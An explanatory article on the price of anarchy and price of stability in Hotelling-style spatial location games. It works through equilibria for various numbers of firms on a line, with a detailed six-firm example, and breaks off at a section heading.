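# Price of anarchy and price of stability in spatial location games with multiple Nash equilibria

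## What is a location game, and what would a planner choose?

A location game is a model in which several firms each choose a site and consumers then choose among the firms. The best site for a firm depends on where its rivals are, so the model belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists apply it to shops on a road, products that differ in some quality such as sweetness, and political parties choosing a position between left and right. The sites that suit the firms are often poor for the people who must travel to them. Two ratios, the price of anarchy and the price of stability, measure how much worse the firms' choices are than the sites that would be best for consumers.

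The model goes back to *Stability in Competition*, in which the American economist Harold Hotelling (1929) described two sellers of an identical good on a line, which could be a town's main street or a railway across a continent. Buyers are spread evenly along the line, carry their purchases home at a cost proportional to the distance, and have no other reason to prefer one seller. Hotelling concluded that the sellers would crowd together and that buyers would travel further than they need to, and he counted this as an argument for socialism over capitalism. He also applied the idea to products and politics. He thought cider merchants make their ciders too alike, and Republicans and Democrats their platforms, for the same reason that shops stand too close together. The economist Anthony Downs later developed the political version, and many authors now speak of the Hotelling-Downs model.

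### The street and its rules

The street is the interval [0,1]. Consumers are spread evenly along it, so a stretch of length 0.3 holds 30 per cent of them. Each of n firms picks one point. All firms sell the same good at the same fixed price, and every consumer buys one unit from the nearest firm. Firms at the same point split the consumers nearest to them equally. A firm's payoff is its market share, the fraction of all consumers it serves.

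Hotelling let his sellers choose prices as well as locations, but d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that his argument fails. When two firms are close together but not at the same point, each can undercut the other and take the whole street, so no pair of prices is stable. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, let the firms randomise their prices and calculated that they would locate 0.27 from the ends of the street, so the crowding at the centre is a result of the simpler game with fixed prices.

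Fixed prices are also realistic for some shops, which compete over location while someone else sets the price. Fournier and Scarsini (2018) give newsstands, pharmacies and franchises as examples in *Location Games on Networks*.

If one firm is at 0.2 and another is at 0.6, the midpoint between them is 0.4. The first firm serves everyone to the left of 0.4, a share of 0.4, and the second serves everyone to the right, a share of 0.6. A half-interval is the stretch of consumers that a location serves on one side, up to the midpoint between it and the next firm or to the end of the street. The firm at 0.2 has two half-intervals of length 0.2, and the firm at 0.6 has half-intervals of length 0.2 and 0.4. A firm alone at its point earns the sum of its two half-intervals.

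### Where two firms settle

The standard prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a choice of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best available while the others' strategies stay fixed. In a location game, a pure Nash equilibrium is a set of locations, one per firm and none picked at random, from which no firm gains by moving alone. Two firms that could both do better by agreeing to move together may still be in equilibrium, because Nash's theory assumes that players act independently.

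With two firms, both stand at 1/2 and each serves half the street. If one moves left to a point y < 1/2, it serves only the consumers to the left of the new midpoint, (y + 1/2)/2, so its share falls below 1/2. A move to the right loses consumers in the same way, so neither firm gains by moving.

The equilibrium with both firms at 1/2 is the only one, as Fournier and Scarsini also record. If the firms are at different points, the left-hand firm's share equals the midpoint between them, which shifts right as that firm moves toward its rival. It therefore gains by moving closer, and so does the right-hand firm. If both firms are at the same point z to the left of the centre, each has a share of 1/2. A firm that moves just to the right of z gets a share close to 1 − z, which is more than 1/2. The mirror image of this argument rules out points to the right of the centre.

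If the firms start at 1/4 and 3/4, which looks like a reasonable layout, the first can raise its share from 0.5 to 0.745 by moving to 0.74. The second, left with 0.255, then moves to 0.73 and gets 0.735. The first moves to 0.72, and the firms continue this way toward the middle. Equilibrium requires only that no firm wants to leave its location, not that the firms got there through such moves. But the moves help explain why the centre is special, since 1/2 is the only location that guarantees a firm at least half the street wherever its rival stands.

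In this example, a firm has no best reply to a rival at 3/4. Its share climbs toward 3/4 as it approaches the rival from the left, drops to 1/2 at the rival's own point, and falls to just under 1/4 immediately to the right. The firm can therefore always improve on a point to the rival's left by moving slightly closer. Because best replies can be missing, an equilibrium may not exist. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many strategies has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. His theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium here, because a street has infinitely many points and the firms do not randomise. Some location games have no pure equilibrium, so one must check each case directly. In the rest of this account, "equilibrium" means a pure Nash equilibrium unless another kind is named.

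### What consumers pay

Fournier and Scarsini measure the efficiency of a layout by its social cost, which is the total distance that consumers travel to the firms they use. The street holds one unit of consumers in all, so this is also the average distance per consumer. The firms' total payoff cannot distinguish between layouts, because every consumer buys from some firm and the market shares always add up to 1. Each consumer also buys one unit whatever the distance, at a price that is the same everywhere, so the layout affects efficiency only through travel.

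To compute this cost, take a half-interval of length L with the firm at one end. Its consumers travel distances spread evenly from 0 to L, an average of L/2. There are L of them, so their total travel is L × L/2 = L²/2. Integrating the distance t from 0 to L gives the same result, which Hotelling used in 1929 with a factor c for the cost of travelling one unit of distance. Here c is 1, but a different value would multiply the cost of every layout equally and leave their comparison unchanged.

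With n firms there are 2n half-intervals, one on each side of each firm. Two firms at the same point fit the count if the two half-intervals that face each other have length zero. Writing L₁, L₂, and so on up to L₂ₙ for the lengths,

social cost = (L₁² + L₂² + … + L₂ₙ²)/2, where L₁ + L₂ + … + L₂ₙ = 1.

For the firms at 0.2 and 0.6, the lengths are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the cost is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.14. The lengths are squared because a half-interval that is twice as long holds twice as many people, who travel twice as far on average. Doubling its length therefore quadruples its contribution to the cost.

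### The planner's layout

A planner who can place the firms anywhere, and who doesn't have to consider whether they would stay there, would choose the layout with the lowest social cost. This layout is the social optimum.

The planner has only locations to decide. For given locations, sending each consumer to the nearest firm already minimises travel, and with equal prices consumers do this of their own accord. (In Hotelling's version with unequal prices, some buyers pass up the nearer shop for a cheaper one, which adds a second source of waste.)

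Since the 2n lengths must add up to 1, their average is always 1/(2n). Write each length as this average plus a deviation, Lⱼ = 1/(2n) + eⱼ, where the deviations add up to zero. Squaring and summing, the cross terms cancel, and

social cost = 1/(4n) + (e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂ₙ²)/2.

The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when every deviation is zero. So the lowest cost is 1/(4n), which the planner reaches by making all half-intervals equal. The first firm is then 1/(2n) from the left end and each later firm is 1/n further along, so firm i is at (2i − 1)/(2n).

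| Firms | Optimal locations | Social cost | Longest journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

The locations for two and three firms are the ones that Hotelling gave for stores run in the public interest.

One can also find the same minimum by separating two ways a layout can waste travel, an approach that *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (Anshelevich, Lin and Prisament, 2026) uses in a more general model. First, a firm may be off-centre in its own territory. The consumers of a firm that serves a share u travel least when it is in the middle, where their total travel is u²/4. Second, territories may be unequal, and the sum of the u²/4 terms is smallest when every firm serves 1/n. With firms at 0.2 and 0.6, the first firm is centred in its territory, but the second is off-centre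 and its territory is too large.

### Two firms, two outcomes

For two firms, the planner chooses 1/4 and 3/4. All four half-intervals have length 1/4, and the social cost is 4 × (1/16)/2 = 1/8. In equilibrium, both firms locate at 1/2. The outer half-intervals have length 1/2 and the inner ones have length zero, so the cost is 2 × (1/4)/2 = 1/4, double the planner's. On a street one kilometre long, the average consumer walks 250 metres to the shop in equilibrium, compared with 125 under the planner's choice, and the longest walk is 500 metres instead of 250.

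The equilibrium cost of 1/4 is the same as with a single well-placed firm, so the second firm does not reduce travel. Consumers between 3/8 and 5/8, a quarter of the population, prefer the equilibrium because they live closer to the centre than to either of the planner's sites. Their savings are small compared with the extra distance that everyone else travels.

Each firm serves half the street in either layout, so the firms gain nothing from the extra walking. They don't stay at 1/4 and 3/4 because either one can take d/2 in market share from its rival by moving inward a small distance d. The same incentive exists in the planner's layout for any larger number of firms. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that the first and last firms can always win consumers by moving toward the middle, because the consumers behind them have no other firm to turn to.

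The result depends in part on the assumption that consumers buy the same amount however far they must travel. Hotelling reasoned that if distant buyers bought less, a firm would have some reason to stay near them, and the two sellers would locate apart, though still closer together than is best for public welfare. He also expected later sellers to join the cluster, but Eaton and Lipsey (1972) found in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered* that on the fixed-price street, all firms gather at one point only when there are two.

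## How are the price of anarchy and the price of stability defined?

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the distance consumers travel in the worst equilibrium for them to the distance they travel under the planner's layout. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, so the two can differ when a game has more than one equilibrium. With two firms on the street, consumers travel twice as far in equilibrium as under the planner's layout, so both ratios are 2.

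Write C(x) for the social cost of a layout x, and let E be the set of all equilibria of the game. Fournier and Scarsini define the ratios as

price of anarchy = (supremum of C(x) over all x in E) / (infimum of C(x) over all layouts x)

price of stability = (infimum of C(x) over all x in E) / (infimum of C(x) over all layouts x).

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that none of them falls below. If one equilibrium has the highest cost, the supremum is that cost. The two terms also cover games with infinitely many equilibria, whose costs may approach a limit without reaching it.

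Both ratios divide by the cost of the social optimum, which is 1/(4n) for n firms on the street. This cost is always above zero, because a finite number of firms cannot stand next to every consumer. The planner may choose any layout, including those that the firms would abandon, so no equilibrium can cost less than the optimum. It follows that

1 ≤ price of stability ≤ price of anarchy.

A price of stability of 1 means the best equilibrium is as good for consumers as the planner's layout, and a price of anarchy of 1 means every equilibrium is that good.

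The planner must use the same number of firms as the market. Fournier and Scarsini leave out the cost of opening a shop, and note that a model with such costs would have to let firms stay out of the market. The two ratios therefore measure how well a given number of shops is placed, not whether there are too many or too few.

### Where the ideas and names come from

Economists studied inefficient equilibria before anyone used these ratios. Dubey (1983; journal version 1986) argued in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* that the equilibria of games with smooth payoffs are generally Pareto inefficient, meaning some other outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. Pareto inefficiency is a yes-or-no property, so it does not measure the size of the loss. Pareto inefficiency also never occurs among the firms in a location game, where one firm can gain market share only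 if another loses it.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the optimum at a conference in 1999. They wanted to know how much performance the internet loses because its users act selfishly and no authority directs them. Computer scientists already measured what an algorithm loses when it lacks information or computing power, and this ratio would measure the loss from a lack of coordination. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou note in the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), that earlier work on networks had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium.

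In their model, agents send traffic over parallel links, and the cost to the system is the expected traffic on the busiest link. Take two agents with one unit of traffic each and two identical links. The optimum is one agent per link, at a cost of 1. Tossing a coin to pick a link is also an equilibrium if both agents do it, since neither link is then better. The agents collide half the time, so the expected traffic on the busiest link is (1 + 2)/2 = 3/2, and the price of anarchy is at least 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the price of anarchy on two identical links is never higher than this, however many agents there are.

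This example also shows that the ratio depends on which equilibria one counts. If the two agents cannot randomise, they use separate links in every equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1.

The 1999 paper called its measure the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the journal version of the 1999 paper uses that name because the older term had fallen out of use.

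Fournier and Scarsini credit the price of stability to Schulz and Stier-Moses (2003), who studied how drivers choose routes on roads with limited capacity in *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks*. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) shows why the best equilibrium matters in this setting. Without capacity limits, all equilibria have the same total travel time. With limits, drivers may stay on a slow road because the faster routes are full. In one example, an equilibrium has half the drivers on a road that takes time M, and the average journey takes (M + 1)/2, compared with 3/2 at the optimum. The price of anarchy therefore grows without bound as M increases, but the price of stability is 1 because the optimum is also an equilibrium.

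The name "price of stability" comes from the 2004 conference paper *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, though Fournier and Scarsini cite the 2008 journal version for it. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers had used the term "optimistic price of anarchy". Anshelevich and colleagues had in mind networks in which a protocol proposes a solution and each user either accepts it or defects. The protocol's designer would like to propose the optimum but has to settle for the best equilibrium, which is the best solution from which no user wants to defect. The ratio measures how much worse this equilibrium is than the optimum.

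In their game, k users build a network and split the cost of each link equally among those who use it. Suppose they all need to connect the same two points and can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone would pay the full cost of the cheap link, also 1, so nobody gains by switching. The price of anarchy is therefore k. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

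### One game or a class of games

The definitions above apply to a single game, with one market and a fixed number of firms. Researchers also use both terms for a whole class of games. In their 2026 paper on facility synergy, Anshelevich and colleagues define both ratios for one instance and then take the largest value over all instances. The price of stability of a class is therefore its value for the game whose best equilibrium is worst relative to the optimum.

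The two-link game has a price of stability of 1, but the 2004 paper on network design proves that the worst value over all such games with k users is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. With four users, this is 25/12, or about 2.08. A game approaches this value if the users have a shared link that costs slightly more than 1 and each user i also has a private link that costs 1/i. If all four share, each pays slightly more than 1/4, so the fourth user leaves for a private link that costs 1/4. The other three now pay slightly more than 1/3 each, so the third user leaves too. This continues until everyone has a private link, which is the only equilibrium and has a total cost of 25/12.

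For many classes of games, researchers prove an upper bound instead of finding the exact worst value. Anshelevich and colleagues, for example, cite a bound of 2 on the price of anarchy for the fixed-price street. The bound is tight because the two-firm game reaches it, but other games in the class may have lower ratios.

Such a bound covers only games that have an equilibrium, because without one there is no equilibrium cost to compare with the optimum, and neither ratio is defined. The street with three firms has no equilibrium. *Popularity in location games* (Fournier and Schröder, 2024) gives another example, in which two firms compete for consumers who prefer firms that many others use. The same pair of locations can then lead to several divisions of the market. If firms are optimistic, each expects the division that favours it most, so a firm that moves close to its rival expects to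 win every consumer. The two firms cannot both have the whole market, so at least one always wants to move, and no equilibrium exists.

When a game has only one equilibrium, it is both the best and the worst, so the two ratios are equal. For two firms on the street, both are 2. The ratios are also equal when several equilibria all have the same cost, as on roads without capacity limits.

### Whose costs count

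In the network design game, the social cost is the sum of what the players pay, so the ratios measure how much the players harm one another. The same approach is not useful in a location game, where the players are firms whose market shares always add up to 1. Both ratios are therefore 1 when measured by the firms' payoffs.

Fournier and Scarsini, and Anshelevich and colleagues (2026), therefore use the consumers' costs. The consumers are not players, because each follows a fixed rule for choosing a firm. The firms care about distance only because it affects how many customers they win. So the ratios for a location game measure a side effect on consumers, which no player tries to reduce.

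Adding up the distances is another choice, because it lets one person's shorter walk make up for another's longer one. If both firms start at 1/2 and one moves to 1/6, no consumer has to travel further and the social cost falls from 1/4 to 1/6. The planner's layout lowers the cost to 1/8, but it makes consumers near the centre travel further.

A planner could instead minimize the longest journey, much as Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou looked at the busiest link. With two firms, the ratio is again 2, because the longest journey in equilibrium is twice as long as in the planner's solution. The two objectives may give different ratios in other games.

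### Why smoothness arguments fail

A common way to bound the price of anarchy is a smoothness argument, which Roughgarden developed in general form. Scarsini's *Games on Networks* gives a short version of the proof. Let SC(x) be the sum of all players' costs in outcome x. For any two outcomes x and y, suppose each player in turn switches from its choice in x to its choice in y while the others stay at x. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the sum of the players' costs, each measured after that player's own switch, is always at most λ SC(y) + μ SC(x).

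Now suppose that x is an equilibrium and y is the optimum. No player can lower its cost by switching alone, so SC(x) is no greater than the sum of the costs after switching. Therefore

SC(x) ≤ λ SC(y) + μ SC(x).

If μ is less than 1, this rearranges to SC(x)/SC(y) ≤ λ/(1 − μ), which bounds the price of anarchy. For example, routing games are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 when the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of the number of users. Their price of anarchy is therefore at most 5/2, and Scarsini shows a four-player game that reaches this bound.

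The first step of the proof works because the social cost is the sum of the players' own costs. Equilibrium limits what a player can gain by switching, and in a location game that gain is in market share. With both firms at 1/2, a firm that moves alone to 1/4 or 3/4 reduces its share from 1/2 to 3/8. This explains why the firm stays at the centre, but does not help compare travel costs of 1/4 and 1/8. Fournier and Scarsini conclude that no useful inequality connects the firms' payoffs with the consumers' costs. They add that nobody had fully developed a smoothness theory for the price of stability either.

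Vetta proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in "valid utility games", a class that includes some games about choosing sites for facilities. Fournier and Scarsini found a location game on a network with a price of anarchy above 2, so location games on networks are outside this class and Vetta's bound does not apply to them.

Their own proof uses the equilibrium conditions to limit the lengths of the half-intervals, then applies majorization, a way to compare how unequal two lists of numbers are when the lists have the same total. One list majorizes another if its largest entry is at least as large, its two largest entries have at least as large a sum, and so on down the list. The equilibrium with two firms has half-intervals of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, with running totals of 1/2, 1, 1 and 1. The planner's four half-intervals of 1/4 have running totals of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, so the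 equilibrium list majorizes the planner's. The social cost is half the sum of the squared lengths, which is never smaller for the more unequal list. The proof therefore links equilibrium to travel cost without going through the firms' payoffs.

### Travel cost or welfare

Some authors measure consumers' welfare instead of how far they travel. Because more welfare is better, the optimum must be in the numerator to keep the ratios at 1 or above. Fournier and Schröder define the price of anarchy as the highest possible welfare divided by the lowest welfare in any equilibrium, and the price of stability as the highest possible welfare divided by the highest welfare in any equilibrium. Other authors invert these ratios and get numbers between 0 and 1, so a ratio of 7/6 here would be 6/7 in their papers. In that convention, the price of anarchy is no larger than the price of stability.

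Fournier and Schröder assume that each purchase is worth θ to the consumer after paying the price, with θ at least 1 so that everyone buys. If popularity has no effect, a consumer's utility is θ minus the distance travelled, and total welfare is θ minus the social cost. For two firms, the planner's layout gives θ − 1/8 and the equilibrium gives θ − 1/4. Both ratios are therefore

(θ − 1/8) / (θ − 1/4).

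| Value of a purchase (θ) | Planner's welfare | Equilibrium welfare | Welfare ratio | Travel-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 1.75 | 15/14 ≈ 1.07 | 2 |
| 10 | 9.875 | 9.75 | 79/78 ≈ 1.01 | 2 |

The shops are in the same places in every row, and the average consumer loses the same 1/8 to extra travel. The welfare ratio tends to 1 as θ grows because that loss becomes a smaller share of what consumers get from a purchase. Multiplying all distances by a constant leaves the travel-cost ratio unchanged, but adding a constant to welfare changes the welfare ratio.

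Fournier and Schröder exclude the firms' payoffs from welfare because these payoffs always add up to 1. This doesn't affect which layout is best, but it does affect the ratio. If a sale is worth 1 to the firm and θ is 1, counting the firms' payoffs adds 1 to both welfare totals and lowers the ratio from 7/6 to 15/14.

If θ is known, one can convert between the two scales. When the optimal travel cost is K and the equilibrium travel cost is rK, the welfare ratio is (θ − K)/(θ − rK). With ten firms on the street, K is 1/40, so at θ = 1 an equilibrium with twice the optimal travel cost has a welfare ratio of only 39/38, or about 1.03. The welfare ratio can therefore be near 1 even when travel cost is proportionally much higher than the optimum.

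So a price of anarchy of 7/6 in one paper and 2 in another may describe the same two shops on the same street. Even two ratios based on cost may not be comparable. In their 2026 paper, Anshelevich and colleagues divide each consumer's distance by the number of firms at the site, since a cluster offers more choice. Two firms at the centre then give a consumer cost of 1/8, the lowest in their model, so the ratio for this layout is 1.

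## Why do location games have many equilibria, and why are two ratios needed?

Eaton and Lipsey showed in the 1975 journal version of their paper that the street has exactly one equilibrium with two, four or five firms, none with three, and infinitely many with six or more. (Layouts that differ only in which firm stands where count as one equilibrium.) In the 1972 version, they had already called multiple equilibria "a pervasive phenomenon" in every one- and two-dimensional space they studied.

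Location games have many equilibria mainly because many firms are indifferent about where they stand. A firm with a neighbour on each side serves half the distance between those neighbours, wherever it stands between them. If the neighbours are at 0.3 and 0.7, the firm's share is 0.2 whether it stands at 0.4 or 0.5. Consumers travel less if it is at 0.5, but the firm gains nothing by moving there.

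### What an equilibrium requires

As under the planner's layout, however, each firm nearest an end gains consumers by moving toward its neighbour, until the two share a point. So in every equilibrium with two or more firms, each outermost firm is paired with its neighbour.

In equilibrium, no more than two firms can share a point. Suppose three do, and the half-intervals on the two sides of the point have lengths a and b, with a at least as large as b. Each firm earns (a + b)/3, which is at most 2a/3. A firm that moves slightly toward the longer side earns a, or just under a if there is no other firm on that side. With more than three firms at the point, each firm there earns even less.

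For two firms at a point, the same move replaces the average of the two half-intervals with the longer one, so either firm would gain from it unless the half-intervals are equal. All pairs must also have half-intervals of the same length, because otherwise a firm in a pair with shorter ones would move next to a pair with longer ones. If this common length is h, every paired firm earns h, the outermost pairs are h from the ends, and the gap between each of these pairs and the next firm is 2h.

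A firm that moves into a gap between two others earns half the length of the gap. So no gap can be longer than 2h, because a paired firm would otherwise move into it. No firm can earn less than h, since any firm could earn almost h by moving just outside one of the end pairs.

Hayashi and Tsuge (2019), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Equilibrium of the Hotelling Model*, proved that for four or more firms, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. In terms of h, a layout is an equilibrium exactly when

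- there is a pair at distance h from each end of the street;
- the gap between each of these pairs and the next firm is 2h;
- no gap is longer than 2h;
- every firm earns at least h.

*Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition* (Bhaskar and Pyne, 2024) gives a similar test that works for any distribution of consumers when firms are at distinct points. Each firm must be at the best available point between its neighbours, and the lowest-earning firm must earn at least as much as a newcomer could earn in any gap. The second condition replaces a separate check of every firm against every distant gap.

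*Fault-Tolerant Hotelling Games* (Avin, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) restates Eaton and Lipsey's shorter set of conditions. The outermost firms must be paired, and no firm's whole market may be smaller than another firm's half-market, meaning the consumers a firm serves on one side. Hayashi and Tsuge object that these two conditions are not sufficient for equilibrium. Their counterexample has eight firms, in pairs at 1/10, 3/10, 7/10 and 9/10. The outer firms earn 0.1 each and the inner firms 0.15. If paired firms split the consumers on both sides equally, no half-market is larger than 0.1, the smallest whole market, so the layout meets both conditions. But a firm that moves from 3/10 to 1/2 earns 0.2. Bhaskar and Pyne agree that the sufficiency claim is false.

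The objection depends on how paired firms share their consumers. *General distribution of consumers in pure Hotelling games* (Fournier, 2018) notes that Eaton and Lipsey did not let two firms occupy the same point. In such a model, paired firms stand a tiny distance apart and each serves its own side. The firm just to the right of 3/10 then has a half-market of 0.2, more than the 0.1 its partner earns, so the example breaks the original condition. In the game where firms can share a point, the example breaks the condition that no gap exceeds 2h, because the middle gap is 0.4 and 2h is 0.2.

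### From three firms to seven

In an equilibrium with three firms, the middle firm would have to be paired with both of the others, but three firms at one point are never in equilibrium. If the firms are instead at 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51, the middle firm has a share of only 0.01 and can raise it to 0.485 by jumping to 0.52. The firm at 0.51 is then in the middle and has the same reason to jump.

Three firms have more than one equilibrium if they may randomise. In one, each firm picks a point at random from the middle half of the street. Osborne and Pitchik (1986), in *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model*, found another, in which one firm always stands at 1/2 and the other two randomise, mostly near 1/4 and 3/4. The central firm expects a share of about 0.40 and the others about 0.30 each.

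Four firms must form two pairs, which divide the line into stretches of length h, 2h and h. These add up to 4h, so h is 1/4 and the pairs stand at 1/4 and 3/4. A fifth firm must stand between the pairs, 2h from each. The lengths then add up to 6h, so the pairs stand at 1/6 and 5/6 and the fifth firm at 1/2. In both cases, the conditions allow only one layout.

With six firms, the conditions do not fix the length m of the gap between the two central firms. From left to right, the lengths are h, 2h, m, 2h and h. They add up to 1 if m = 1 − 6h, and m may be anything from 0 to 2h. Each further firm adds another gap of unfixed length, so n firms have n − 5 of them.

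The indifference is clearest with seven firms. Two firms are at 1/9, two at 8/9, and one each at 3/9 and 6/9. The seventh firm has a share of 1/6 anywhere from 4/9 to 5/9, and every one of these layouts is an equilibrium. The social cost is about 0.0509 with the seventh firm in the middle of that range and about 0.0525 with it at either end, but consumers bear the whole difference.

These results hold only if consumers are spread evenly. Suppose the density of consumers rises slightly from left to right. A firm between two neighbours still serves a stretch of fixed length, but the stretch now holds more people the further right the firm moves. No firm can then remain alone at its point, so all firms must be paired. Neighbouring pairs must also draw equal numbers of consumers from the gap between them, but the midpoint divides the gap into equal lengths, and the right-hand half holds more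 people. With more than one pair, no layout meets both requirements.

Fournier proves that a slope of this kind, however gentle, removes every equilibrium for three or more firms. Osborne and Pitchik report a similar result for five or more firms when the density is strictly concave or strictly convex. Eaton and Lipsey warned that results from the evenly spread case "do not generalize to any other density function". The continuum of equilibria is therefore a property of the standard model, and real streets with uneven populations may not have it.

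### Six firms in full

If the distance from each end to the nearest pair is x, the six firms stand as pairs at x and 1 − x and single firms at 3x and 1 − 3x. Each paired firm earns x. Each single firm earns x from the side facing the nearest pair and half of the middle gap, (1 − 6x)/2, from the other side, for a total of 1/2 − 2x.

The table lists every kind of move for a firm in the left-hand pair and for the single firm at 3x. The other firms' moves are mirror images of these.

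| Firm that moves | Where it goes | What it then earns | No gain if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, earning x | Outside either pair | Less than x | Always |
| | A gap between a pair and a single firm | x | Always |
| | The middle gap | (1 − 6x)/2 | x ≥ 1/8 |
| | The point of a single firm | 1/4 − x | x ≥ 1/8 |
| | The point of the other pair | 2x/3 | Always |
| Single, earning 1/2 − 2x | Elsewhere between its neighbours | 1/2 − 2x | Always |
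| | The gap between the other single firm and the far pair | x | x ≤ 1/6 |
| | Outside either pair | Less than x | x ≤ 1/6 |
| | The point of the other single firm | 1/4 − x/2 | x ≤ 1/6 |
| | The point of the nearer pair | (1/2 − x)/3 | x ≤ 1/5 |
| | The point of the far pair | 2x/3 | x ≤ 3/16 |

All these conditions hold when x is between 1/8 and 1/6, so every such x gives an equilibrium. If x is less than 1/8, the middle gap is wide enough that a paired firm would gain by moving into it. At x = 1/6, the middle gap closes and the two single firms become a third pair at 1/2. Avin and colleagues exclude this last layout because their firms cannot share a point, but their equilibria can come arbitrarily close to it.

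To find the social cost, count the half-intervals. Six have length x, two have length (1 − 6x)/2, and the four between paired firms have length zero. Half the sum of the squares is

social cost = 3x² + (1 − 6x)²/4 = 1/16 + 12(x − 1/8)².

The second form shows that the cost is lowest at x = 1/8 and rises steadily up to x = 1/6. The planner's layout for six firms has a cost of 1/24.

| x | Locations | Share of an outer firm | Share of a central firm | Social cost | Ratio to optimum |
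|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8 (two), 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 (two) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1.5 |
| 3/20 | 0.15 (two), 0.45, 0.55, 0.85 (two) | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 1.68 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 (two), 1/2 (two), 5/6 (two) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 2 |

Since the conditions allow no other layouts, the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1.5. In the best equilibrium, the six firms occupy the four sites a planner would choose for four firms, so the two extra firms do not reduce consumers' travel. In the worst equilibrium, they occupy the three sites a planner would choose for three firms.

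In the worst equilibrium for consumers, the firms divide the street equally, each serving a sixth of it. In the best equilibrium, the two central firms each earn twice as much as any of the other four, so the firms would disagree about which equilibrium they prefer.

### What each ratio answers

The price of anarchy gives a guarantee when nobody can choose the equilibrium. Six firms may settle at any x from 1/8 to 1/6, depending on history or chance, but consumers' total travel is never more than twice the optimum. The guarantee holds only if the firms reach an equilibrium. If all six stood at one end of the street, the social cost would be 1/2, twelve times the optimum.

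The price of stability applies when someone can propose a layout but cannot enforce it, as with the protocol designer in the network design game. Suppose a town council suggests the planner's six sites, at 1/12, 3/12 and so on. The first firm can raise its share from 1/6 to nearly 1/4 by moving next to the second, so the layout is not stable. If the council instead suggests the equilibrium with x = 1/8, no firm gains by leaving its site.

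The firms have no reason to stay either. A firm at 1/8 could move to 1/4 and still earn 1/8. Its former partner, now alone at the end, would then want to move as well, and the layout would break down. The council cannot avoid this by suggesting a different equilibrium. With four or more firms, the gap next to an end pair is always 2h, so a firm in that pair can move into it without loss. The price of stability assumes that indifferent firms stay where they are.

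The gap between the two ratios measures how much depends on which equilibrium the firms reach. On a street one kilometre long, the average consumer walks about 83 metres in the worst equilibrium, 62.5 in the best and 42 under the planner's layout. Moving the firms from the worst equilibrium to the best would save the average consumer about 21 metres. The council would have to persuade several firms to move together, and four of them would lose market share, but it would not need to hold them there because no firm would gain by moving away alone. The council could save the remaining 21 metres only if it could stop firms from moving. Divided by the average walk under the planner's layout, the first saving is the price of anarchy minus the price of stability, and the second is the price of stability minus 1.

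Neither ratio alone shows how much the outcome depends on which equilibrium the firms reach. The price of anarchy is 2 with both four and six firms. But four firms have only one equilibrium, so a council that can only make suggestions cannot help consumers, whereas with six firms it may be able to remove half of the excess travel. Reporting only the price of stability would suggest that six firms cause 50 per cent extra travel, when they may cause 100 per cent.

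Averaging the ratio over all equilibria can hide whether the choice of equilibrium matters. With six firms, the average is 5/3 if every x from 1/8 to 1/6 is equally likely. Five firms have the same ratio, but they have only one equilibrium, with a social cost of 1/12 against an optimum of 1/20. The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, because the equilibrium conditions determine which layouts are stable but not how likely each one is. If every ratio from 1.5 to 2 is equally likely instead, the six-firm average is 1.75.

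### Many layouts or many consumer reactions

In the six-firm game, all the multiplicity is in the firms' locations. Once the firms have chosen their sites, each consumer goes to the nearest one, and every layout has one set of market shares and one social cost. (Consumers exactly halfway between two firms could go to either, but they are too few to affect any share.)

This changes if consumers prefer popular firms, as in Fournier and Schröder's example. The same locations may then have several market equilibria, which are divisions of consumers among firms such that no consumer wants to switch, given what the others choose. A set of locations no longer has a single social cost, and a firm must predict how consumers will react to know what it would gain by moving. Identifying the equilibria in locations, and then comparing the best and the worst, therefore requires an assumption about what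 firms expect consumers to do.

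## How do the ratios change with the number of firms on a line or a circle?

With consumers spread evenly, the price of anarchy on both a line and a circle is 2 for an even number of firms and slightly less for an odd number. The price of stability is always 1 on a circle, but on a line it falls from 2 toward 1 as the number of firms grows. *Hotelling Games on Networks* (Fournier and Scarsini, 2014) gives the full formulas, and its later version contains most of the proofs used here.

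### Why the ratio cannot exceed 2

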